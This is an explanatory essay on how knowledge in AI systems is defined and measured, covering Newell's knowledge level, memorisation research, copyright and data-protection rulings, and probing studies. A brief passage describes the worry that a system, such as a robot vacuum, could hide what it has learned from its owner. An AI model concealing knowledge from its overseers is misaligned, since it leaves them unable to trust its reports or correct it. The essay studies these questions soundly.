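Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, thought the field could do without most of this. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1981) defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent to work out its behaviour from a single principle, which Newell calls the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

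People use it all the time. If a friend wants to have dinner at a restaurant and knows where it is, we can predict where she will be at eight without knowing anything about her brain. Similarly, when programmers say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions, they mean that the program as it stands wouldn't find the right move however long it ran.

On this account, no part of the machine is the knowledge. Newell argues this from a chess position, where the relevant facts include whether the queen can take the pawn, whether it can do so next move, and what happens if the bishop moves first. An observer can't say in advance where the list of relevant facts ends, so no finite structure in the machine could be that list. The machine contains a representation, which Newell sums up as "Knowledge + Access" because it delivers parts of the knowledge,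 each requiring some computation.

The most serious objection is that this account ascribes far too much knowledge to an agent. If an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, then anyone who has learned the axioms of arithmetic knows every theorem. Newell accepts the objection but replies that the account is only an approximation. He says it works well for predicting that people will find the bedroom in their own house, but predicting what a student will make of new axioms in a short time requires studying the actual processing. The reply is reasonable, but it gives no general way to tell beforehand how far to trust the approximation.

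Newell also explains why AI researchers ignore the traditional definition. They assume that all knowledge contains errors but still call it knowledge, so from a philosopher's point of view they deal only with belief systems. ISO/IEC's definition continues that practice four decades later.

The rock and the camera select no actions, so ascribing knowledge to them explains nothing. An observer who has tried the grass network only on photographs of sheep in meadows will ascribe to it knowledge of what sheep look like, and will predict every output correctly. When the network then outputs "sheep" for an empty meadow, the observer has to ascribe to it the knowledge that green means sheep, which predicts the earlier outputs as well as the new one. So for Newell the network does have knowledge, but not the knowledge it seemed to have, and the observer finds this out only by thinking to try a photograph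 of a meadow without sheep.

### Looking for knowledge in the physics

Judging a system by its choices is risky if the system might hide what it knows. *The accumulation of knowledge* (Alex Flint, 2021), a series of posts on AI alignment forums, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has unexpectedly built up a detailed model of human psychology. Its owner would want to find this out before the robot acted on it, and without having to trust the robot's answers. Flint therefore looks for a physical definition of knowledge, which would say what to measure in a region of the world to show that knowledge is building up there. The satellite tracker in the previous section comes from this series.

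One account is that knowledge resembles what it is about. A chart drawn on a sailing ship fits this account, since it looks more like the coast each day as the cartographer works. But if a computer stores the same chart as a file, the charges in its memory look nothing like a coastline. Stored footage and trained weights don't resemble what they are about either.

Mutual information, a measure of how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the computer encodes the chart. Flint imagines a computer with a camera that finds an object in a shipping container and records its position. Over many trials with the object in different places, the computer's state depends on the object's position, but so does the state of its metal case, because light from the object also strikes the case and leaves minute changes in it. By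 the same measure, the orbiting rock holds a great deal of knowledge about human affairs. One commenter on the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), accepted this conclusion. Flint replied that it doesn't help an owner decide whether to switch off the vacuum cleaner.

Flint next counts only digital states, such as the zeros and ones in a computer's memory, which are enough to predict what the machine will do next wherever its individual electrons are. This excludes the rock, which has no such states, but not the camera. Suppose a program turns a year of the camera's footage into a small model of who comes and goes. The model can't hold more information about the building than the footage does, because the program adds no new observations, and it will usually hold much less. By this measure, replacing the footage with the model would destroy knowledge,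 when it should count as a gain.

Flint's last attempt, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, measures knowledge by how much a system's performance drops when its surroundings are suddenly changed. In his example, a go-kart films the track, works out the shape of the coming turn, and plans for it. If someone could freeze the world and swap a right turn for a left turn, the go-kart would take the left turn worse than if it had approached it in the ordinary way, because it had already partly committed to going right. A cruder go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall would do no worse than usual. This would still be true if it saved all its sensor data to a hard drive, so recording data, as a camera does, does not count as knowledge under this test.

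This definition fails for a ship whose crew draws an accurate chart and then sinks with it. Nobody's actions ever depended on the chart, so by this definition there was no knowledge, although anyone on board could have watched the chart being made. A commenter replied that one could also open the go-kart's hard drive and find accurate recordings, so either both the chart and the recordings count as knowledge or neither does. The commenter suggested that the difference might be how much computing it takes to get from each to a decision about where to turn.

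Flint's rejection of this last definition is the least convincing of the four. The test already involves imagining that someone swapped the turn, so it seems a small step to imagine that someone handed the chart to a navigator. The difficulty is in choosing the navigator, because a clever enough one could get the coastline from the hard drive, and a far cleverer one might get it from the rock.

The swapped-turn test also gives an odd result when applied to the grass network's training. In a country where sheep stand on snow, the network will do worse than one trained there from the start. By Flint's test, it has therefore accumulated knowledge of its old surroundings, and the worse its rule works elsewhere, the more knowledge it has.

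### What the standard gains and loses

| Account | Rock | Camera | Grass network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | No | No | Yes |
| Ackoff's pyramid | No | No | Probably, as know-how |
| Justified true belief | No | No | No |
| Belief caused by information | No | No | No |
| Knowledge level | No | No | Yes, that green means sheep |
| Resemblance | No | No | No |
| Mutual information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
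| Digital states | No | Yes | Yes |
| Swapped-turn test | No | No | Yes |

ISO/IEC leaves belief out of its account of knowledge, which avoids the question that split the philosophers and computer scientists in the survey. An engineer can write down what knowledge a system contains without deciding whether the system has a mind.

The standard's wording does not require knowledge to be true, so a full list of the animal network's knowledge would include "green means sheep", the item an auditor most needs to see. If only true, justified beliefs counted as knowledge, the list would leave that item out.

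The requirement of abstraction also distinguishes the sunken chart from the hard drive full of sensor readings. A cartographer abstracted the chart from many sightings and organised it for navigation, so under 3.1.21 it is knowledge whether or not anyone ever steers by it. The sensor readings aren't knowledge, because they haven't been abstracted.

However, justification would distinguish the grass network from a second network that recognises sheep by their wool and faces. On photographs of meadows with sheep, the two may score exactly the same, and in the standard's sense both have knowledge. A buyer can check whether their answers are true by comparing them with the right ones, but a high score doesn't show why they are true, and the reason determines whether they will still be true for sheep on snow.

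The standard's reliance on goals causes a problem of its own. If the goal in its definition of knowledge must be set by humans, then a vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology might not count as knowledge, because nobody wanted it for cleaning floors. The definition works well for what engineers meant a system to learn, but covering the unintended learning that worried Flint would require a broader reading of "goal-oriented" than the standard's.

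## Memorised examples and abstracted rules

Under ISO/IEC 22989, what a system retains is knowledge only if it is abstracted, so trained weights don't automatically qualify. A network might store its training examples one by one, like the office controller that logged 8,760 temperature readings, or it might learn a rule that covers them. Large networks do both, and researchers can estimate how much of each.

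### How to tell memorising from generalising

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model's ability to reproduce a training text does not reliably show that it has memorised the text. With enough effort, people can get a language model to output almost any string, and a model can also produce a text by working it out. In one of their examples, a training text asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that is good at arithmetic could get this right without having seen it.

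They measure compression instead. A language model assigns every text a probability, and a compression program using the model needs fewer bits to record a more probable text. A text with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1,024. Memorising a text reduces the number of bits needed to record it, but so does being good at grammar or arithmetic.

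To separate the two, Morris and colleagues add a reference model, which stands for what general patterns alone would predict. For a text x:

memorised bits = (bits for x with the reference model) − (bits for x with both models)

"With both models" means using whichever of the two gives x the higher probability, so the result can't be negative. Whatever the reference model could have predicted counts as generalisation, which they describe as knowledge about the process that generated the data. That is close to how the standard uses the word. Some made-up numbers show how the formula works:

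| Training text | Bits with the reference model | Bits with both models | Memorised bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to the power of 100, with its answer | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A private person's home address | 60 | 4 | 56 |
| A speech that thousands of websites quote | 12 | 2 | 10 |

The speech takes only 12 bits because the reference model has memorised it too, which is a weakness of the formula. In their experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models whose training data included the texts they were studying. A model could therefore memorise a famous speech word for word, and the formula would count most of that as generalisation.

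### What happens when a model is full

Random strings avoid this problem because they contain no general patterns to learn. Morris and colleagues built strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token takes 11 bits and each string takes 704. They then trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on different-sized collections of these strings and added up the memorised bits.

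The models memorised small collections of strings completely. As the collections grew, the total amount memorised rose, then levelled off at a limit that depended on the model's size. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 35,700 strings. Across the models, the limit was around 3.6 bits per parameter. Each parameter took up 16 bits of memory, so most of that space wasn't storing strings. Doubling the memory to 32 bits per parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

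Other studies have found figures lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test on another family of small transformers, using random labels, and found 0.78. Earlier work that Morris and colleagues cite put the figure at about 2. Each figure is the amount that models stored under a particular training procedure, and a better procedure might let them store more. In all of these studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

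Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the highest figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, holds at that size, the model can memorise about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. It therefore can't have kept more than a tiny fraction of its training text word for word.

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real web text, after removing duplicates. The models again memorised until they were full, but this text also contained patterns they could learn. A model's predictions on unseen text got worse just before the amount of training text exceeded its capacity. Past that point, the memorised bits declined and the predictions improved. One explanation they suggest is that a full model can add a new example only by sharing storage among examples, which means finding what the examples have in common. Similarly, a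 controller with room for two numbers can't keep five temperature readings, but it can keep the 18 and the 2 in T = 18 + 2h.

They also checked how often a model could complete a text from its training data. With very small training sets, it completed all of them. With very large ones, it completed them only as often as texts it had never seen, so the remaining successes were due to generalisation.

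This is good evidence that abstraction happens, and that large training sets force it. It doesn't show that the abstraction is complete or that the rules are good. Researchers have recovered rules that people can write down from only a few networks, including a small one that learned modular addition.

### Whole books

A model can store an average of 0.002 bits per token and still hold some texts in full. A novel of half a million characters takes 4 million bits uncompressed, at eight bits per character. By the same estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold about 250 billion bits, so the novel would use about 0.0016 per cent of its capacity.

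In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments to test whether 14 models with publicly downloadable parameters had memorised text from 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which it could reproduce almost word for word.

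Repetition probably explains much of this. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their text, whereas developers of commercial models train on web text that contains many copies and quotations of popular books. The legal scholar Farmaki cites similar research on images, which found that models mostly memorise pictures that are repeated in the training set.

Under a strict reading of entry 3.1.21, the stored novel is information but not knowledge, because the model has abstracted nothing from it. In practice, information and knowledge are hard to separate inside the network. A model that already predicts English well needs to store only the places where the novel departs from its predictions, so the verbatim copy depends on abstracted rules of English. An engineer couldn't delete the rules and keep the novel, and deleting the novel without damaging anything else may also be difficult.

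### Accurate orbits and the wrong law

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by abstracting something other than the rule people hoped for, as the grass network did with sheep. Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of failure using the motion of planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*.

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained that they do so because the Sun pulls on each planet with a force proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A planet twice as far away feels a quarter of the pull. Kepler's ellipses are enough to forecast where a planet will be, but Newton's law also explains falling apples and tides.

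Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on planetary orbits until it could forecast them accurately. To find out whether it had acquired Newton's law in the process, they used what they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another, like the engineer's preference for a straight line through five temperature readings. The probe works like this:

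1. Give the trained model a small amount of data on a new task that depends on the suspected rule. Here, the task was to predict the force on a planet.
2. Let the model extend this to cases it hasn't been given.
3. Check whether it extends the data as the rule would.

A model that already represented gravity should need only a few examples to get the rest right, but this one failed to do so. Vafa and colleagues ran its predicted forces through symbolic regression, a technique that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and got a nonsensical law of force. More data seemed unlikely to help, since the training sets already ran to 20 billion tokens. They also found that models which do better on such probes do better when engineers retrain them for new tasks that depend on the same rule, so the failure has practical consequences.

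Despite this result, the model had knowledge of orbits under the standard, because it had retained something abstracted that served its goal. Nobody had trained it to predict forces, and Kepler couldn't have predicted them either. But its forecasts don't show that it had knowledge of gravity.

A reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), addresses why the failure happened, and its subtitle suggests that inductive biases guide a transformer towards one kind of model or the other. This is plausible. A network that can look back over a planet's whole track can continue the curve without using a force, whereas one that receives only the planet's latest position and velocity would have to find some equivalent of the Sun's pull. If so, the 2025 failure resulted from a particular design and doesn't show that transformers can't learn physical laws.

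### Two courts on what a model contains

Copyright protects a song's words but not the grammar or rhyming patterns it shares with other songs. Whether a model has memorised or generalised can therefore decide a lawsuit. In November 2025, two courts reached opposite results a week apart.

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in two of the models behind ChatGPT, 4 and 4o. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* describes the court's test, under which a model has memorised a text if it repeatedly gives the same or much the same text in answer to simple prompts, without searching the web. The court left open how memorisation works and, according to the law firm CMS, considered it irrelevant that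 the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters.

German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court accepted this exception for copies made while assembling the training data but not for the training itself. The court also held OpenAI liable for what the models produced. According to the court's headnotes (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), responsibility can shift to a user who provokes an output, but simple prompts are not enough to shift it.

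The requirement of simple prompts partly answers Morris and colleagues' objection that people can get a model to output almost anything. A long lyric that comes back word for word after a plain request is very unlikely to be the product of general rules about German songs. However, a model's failure to reproduce a text doesn't show that it hasn't memorised it, because networks can also retain things they don't output when prompted.

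The English case concerned photographs. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its complaint about the training because it couldn't show that any of it took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, decided in the High Court on 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an infringing copy. But it has to contain a copy, and she found that these weights had never contained one. She called them "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

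Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) reproduces expert evidence on whether a model's weights store its training images. One of the datasets was about 220 terabytes, while the file of weights was 3.44 gigabytes, some 64,000 times smaller. The expert concluded that the weights could not store all the training images. That is certainly right, but it doesn't rule out their storing some of them. A thousand pictures of 100 kilobytes each would take up only 3% of the file. The experts also agreed that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the images. This is also weak evidence that no images are stored, since a compressed photograph doesn't directly store pixel values either, yet still contains the picture.

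The judge had little reason to go into this, because Getty never claimed that the weights contained any of its photographs. Farmaki notes that the court therefore had no evidence of memorisation, and that a model which does memorise could lead to a different ruling. The two judgments are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggested, because the Munich court had lyrics that the model reproduced on request, while both sides in London accepted that the photographs weren't in the weights. The courts do seem to differ on how much the form of storage matters, and an English case with good evidence of memorised photographs would test that.

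In the English case, early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put Getty's watermarks on newly generated images, and according to the law firm Wiggin (2025) the judge found limited trade mark infringement. The watermark is hard to classify as either a memorised example or an abstracted rule. The model reproduced a particular design, but it could learn that design only because many different photographs shared it. In the terms of entry 3.1.21, the model had abstracted the watermark from the photographs and so had knowledge that its makers didn't want.

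Neither copyright ruling is final. On 16 December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, and the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) records her view that reasonable lawyers may differ on what "infringing copy" means. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy because making it involved copying, whether or not any copy remains in it. If that is the law, memorisation no longer matters to this kind of claim. Fairhurst (2026), in *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, doubts that the appeal can be limited to questions of law, because the ruling rested partly on evidence and partly on Getty's concessions.

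OpenAI's case was still under appeal at the Higher Regional Court in Munich at the end of July 2026. By then GEMA had largely won a second case in the same lower court, against the music generator Suno, though that judgment isn't final either. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The German music site laut.de reports in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that Suno denied directly copying the songs but admitted having used "Forever Young" during development.

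### Personal data in a model

The same question arises for personal data. If a model contains any, European data protection law applies to the model itself, and that law gives people the right to have their data corrected or erased. A company can pass on a model much more freely if it contains none.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. The Board concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and must be assessed case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it, and very unlikely that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Both assessments must take into account all the means that someone is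 reasonably likely to use.

Like the Munich court, the Board asks what people can get out of a model rather than what the stored numbers look like. But the Board looks at the risk of a leak, so a regulator needn't wait for one to happen. It also expects the company to document why its model is anonymous, whereas in the English case Getty would have had to prove that the weights contained its photographs.

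Morris and colleagues calculate that a standard attack can't tell whether an average text was in the training data of a model trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. They say this includes all contemporary language models. The result is reassuring about the average person, but it is of limited use for judging the risk to someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages.

Another risk is that an attacker can tell whether a text was in the training data, even when the model can't reproduce it. In some of the experiments on smaller training sets, the attack identified training texts with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, although the model couldn't reproduce any of them. If a clinic trains a model on its patients' letters, an outsider who can tell that a particular letter was in the training data learns that its author was a patient there.

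## Information a network holds and knowledge it can use

A network can hold information that it can't use. For example, an attacker may be able to detect that a clinic's model was trained on a patient's letter, even though the model can't reproduce the letter. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, exactly measures how much information a network holds but doesn't account for how hard that information is to extract.

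### What Shannon's measure counts

Suppose half of a bank's past borrowers defaulted. Predicting whether a particular borrower did is then like predicting a coin toss, so there is one bit of uncertainty. The bank also recorded whether each borrower had missed a payment. Half of them had, and 80% of those defaulted, compared with 20% of the rest. Once the record is available, the log₂(1/p) formula from the previous section gives 0.32 bits for the likelier outcome and 2.32 for the less likely one. On average that is:

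0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72

The record has reduced the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72. The difference, 0.28 bits, is the mutual information between the record and the outcome. In general:

mutual information of X and Y = (uncertainty about Y) − (uncertainty about Y given X)

Now suppose a clerk copies the records and gets one in ten wrong at random. The copy's mutual information with the outcome is only 0.17 bits. If the clerk instead writes "blue" for every yes and "green" for every no, the mutual information stays at 0.28 bits, because anyone can reverse the change. Nothing the clerk does with the records alone can raise it above 0.28, because processing X can't increase its mutual information with Y. This rule is called the data processing inequality.

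The inequality means that the presence of information in a neural network can't show that the network has learned anything. In the small loan network from the first section, neurons A, B and C take three numbers about an applicant as input. Anyone who has the neurons' three activations can undo the curve and solve three equations to get those numbers back, so the layer has lost no information. With exact arithmetic, the same is true of almost any other weights, including the random ones a network starts with. By Shannon's measure, then, an untrained layer of this kind holds exactly as much information about borrowers as a trained one. Flint similarly rejected mutual information as a definition of knowledge because even a computer's metal case has some.

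An encrypted file is an even clearer case. If the bank encrypts its loan records with a public key, only one set of records matches the encrypted file, and someone with unlimited computing power could find it. The file therefore has the same mutual information with the defaults as the original records, although a loan officer who opens it learns nothing.

### What a limited decoder can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, deal with the encrypted file by limiting the reader. First, someone chooses a family of decoders, such as all single neurons or all programs that finish within an hour. Then:

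usable information from X to Y = (bits the best decoder in the family needs to predict Y without X) − (bits the best decoder in the family needs with X)

If the family includes every possible decoder, usable information is the same as mutual information. For realistic decoders, an encrypted file has almost no usable information about the defaults until someone decrypts it.

A two-digit code shows the same effect without cryptography. For each borrower, a clerk tosses a coin to choose 0 or 1 and writes it down. The clerk then writes the same digit again if the borrower repaid, or the other digit if the borrower defaulted.

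| First digit | Second digit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Repaid |
| 1 | 1 | Repaid |
| 0 | 1 | Defaulted |
| 1 | 0 | Defaulted |

Together the digits determine the outcome, so if half the borrowers default, the mutual information is 1 bit. But a single neuron can't compute the outcome from the digits. To give 01 and 10 a higher output than 00, it needs a positive weight on each digit, and then 11 gets the highest output of all, although that borrower repaid. The best a single neuron can do is predict a 50% chance of default for every borrower, so for this family the usable information is zero. If an earlier layer outputs 1 when the digits differ and 0 when they match, a single neuron can predict the outcome from that layer's output, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

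Xu and colleagues describe this as creating information through computation, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) objects that computation only makes existing information more usable, so the inequality still holds. They disagree only about what to call the process. The purpose of a network's layers is to make information usable in this way. They can't add information about the input, but they can rearrange it until the last layer, usually a simple decoder, can read the answer.

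The drawback is that the amount of information a layer holds about defaults now depends on which decoder the researcher chooses.

### The structure a limited learner can acquire

Usable information measures how well a limited decoder predicts, but not how much it had to learn to do so. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of the second quantity. Among all programs that run within a given time limit, they take the one that makes this total smallest:

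(length of the program) + (average length of the data when compressed with the program)

The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, and the length of the compressed data is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with limited computing power can find, while time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. In a long log of office temperatures, a rule like T = 18 + 2h would count toward epiplexity, and the unpredictable tenths of a degree would count toward time-bounded entropy.

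An encrypted file looks random to anyone without the key, so they can learn almost nothing from it. Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from a truly random one. The output has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved.

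Their experiments with cellular automata show how different these quantities can be. A cellular automaton here is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly, so there was little structure and little randomness. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the result looked completely random. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they learned more structure. All three rules are equally short, and each fully determines the final row from the first, so by Shannon's measure the final row contains no information that wasn't in the first.

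Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity from training. The simpler of their two methods adds up how much worse the model's predictions were at each step of training than at the end. A model that improves a lot over a long time has learned a lot of structure. This method typically gives figures several times larger than the more rigorous method does, so it is better for ranking datasets than for counting bits. With the rigorous method, web text had more epiplexity than records of chess games, which had more than small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact values of pixels.

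A learner with limited compute may also need to learn more structure than the process that generated the data contains. A model with enough compute can predict the result of 48 steps of rule 54 by applying the rule 48 times. A model with less compute has to learn which patterns emerge, how they travel and what happens when they collide. In one experiment, epiplexity rose with compute until the model could apply the rule step by step, then dropped sharply. Two networks can therefore predict equally well even if one has learned a short rule and the other a long list of patterns.

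Epiplexity comes close to what ISO/IEC 22989 calls "abstracted" information, because it leaves out whatever a learner can only memorise as noise. But it doesn't measure the other half of the standard's definition, organisation for a goal. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure helps with a particular task. Epiplexity is also a property of a dataset and a computing budget, so it can't show whether a given network contains a particular piece of knowledge, such as where the discs are on a game board.

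### Reading activations with a probe

For that question, researchers use probes. To find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, for example, they do the following:

1. Run the trained model on many sentences without changing its weights, and save the activations of one layer for each word.
2. Label each word as a noun, a verb and so on.
3. Train a small separate model, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations.
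4. Test the probe on sentences that it wasn't trained on.

The simplest probe is linear. It only computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. In Xu and colleagues' terms, its score indicates how much information about parts of speech linear decoders can use.

A high score is ambiguous, however, because the probe has been trained too. If a layer keeps all the information in its input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it, even if the model never did. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) suggested checking for this with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always be labelled a verb and "ran" an adjective. No language model has learned these labels, so the probe can only succeed by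 memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with these results in per cent:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

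All three probes perform about equally well on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden neurons learns random labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control is therefore pure memorisation, which isn't much like the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that control tasks would rank as the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the paper point to the opposite conclusion. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

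Even with a perfect control, a probe can find information that the rest of the network doesn't use. A car's fuel gauge, similarly, accurately represents how much petrol is in the tank, but the engine doesn't use the gauge, so bending the needle won't stop the car. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to alter its internal representation of that information and check whether its output changes.

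### Changing the activations

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their colour, and every move must flip at least one disc. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model was given only lists of moves such as E3 and D6, without the rules or the board, and learned to predict a legal next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

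Memorisation doesn't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy made errors only 0.02% of the time on games it could not have memorised.

They then tried to read the board from the activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the worry that such a probe might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and work out the board itself. The probes' failure on the untrained network is some evidence against this, since that network's activations also carry information about the moves.

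The intervention is better evidence. Li and colleagues chose one disc and adjusted the network's activations until the probe classified that disc as the opposite colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned from examples how to respond to those boards. It seems to have been using the same information that the probe detected.

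The probe didn't need to be complicated. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network but changed the labels from black, white and empty to mine, yours and empty, where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. Accuracy at the best layer rose from 75% to 99.6%.

Colour depends on owner and turn in the same way as in the example of the clerk's two-digit code. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and white in the other two cases. A linear decoder can therefore fail to recover the colour even when the network represents both the owner and the turn perfectly. The researchers had tested for colour when they should have tested for owner. A linear probe is also too simple to work out which discs have been flipped, so the objection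 that the probe computes the board is much weaker. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

However, the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves before the layer where the whole board becomes readable. They suggest that it also uses shortcuts, which may suffice when few squares are empty. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies a tougher baseline, how well the board can be predicted from the squares each player has played on, without working out any flips. Against that baseline, the evidence that the network tracks the board is strongest when the labels are "mine" and "yours".

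*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that later research also found the network's representation of the board to be fragile, especially for different boards that allow the same next moves. The paper itself finds that the network represents squares better when they matter for the next move. This makes sense because the network was trained only to list legal moves, so it doesn't need an accurate representation of discs that don't affect them. Similarly, the office controller that only had to detect faults could discard the starting temperature. The network has knowledge of the board in the ISO/IEC sense, but that knowledge is organised for a narrower goal than playing Othello.

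### Facts a model can recite but not use

The Othello network was using the information, but researchers had to find the right way to read it. Conversely, a model can store a fact but be unable to apply it to an ordinary question.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with 100,000 invented people. They avoided real people because nobody can be sure which questions about them were already in a model's online training data. Each invented person had a short biography containing six facts. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. The researchers trained language models from scratch on all the biographies. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?", and tested them on the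 other half.

When each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models could reproduce the biographies but answered the questions poorly, with accuracy sometimes as low as 0%. Neither larger models nor longer training solved the problem. The models had been trained on questions about tens of thousands of people, so unfamiliarity with questions did not explain the failure. Accuracy improved greatly when the training data contained several differently worded biographies of each person, or the same sentences in a different order.

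Probes suggested why. When a model was trained on varied biographies, a nearly linear probe could read a person's facts from the activations at their name, but without variation the facts were spread over the other words of the biography. A model trained without variation can presumably complete "She completed her education with a focus on" after the preceding sentences, but a question supplies only the name.

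The researchers also made the facts accessible by mixing questions about half of the people into the original training. The models then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. The figure was 77.7% for more realistic biographies written by another language model. So how a model stores a fact depends on what else it is learning to do at the time, and adding questions later may be too late.

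It is unclear whether the recited biographies are knowledge under entry 3.1.21, even if single facts can count. They are organised well enough for the goal of continuing a biography, but not for answering questions. An auditor who tested the model only with questions would conclude that the facts aren't there, which would be a serious mistake if the facts were real people's addresses.

### Answers a model ranks well but doesn't give

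Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for a similar gap in ordinary language models. They needed a definition of knowledge that would apply equally to what a model outputs and to what its activations contain. Their definition starts from a question, a set of plausible answers, and some method of scoring the answers:

knowledge of the fact = share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher

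The full definition averages this over every phrasing of the question, although the study used only one. A score of 1 means perfect knowledge. A scoring method is external if it uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, and internal if it can also use the activations. The model has "hidden knowledge" if an internal method measures more knowledge than every external one.

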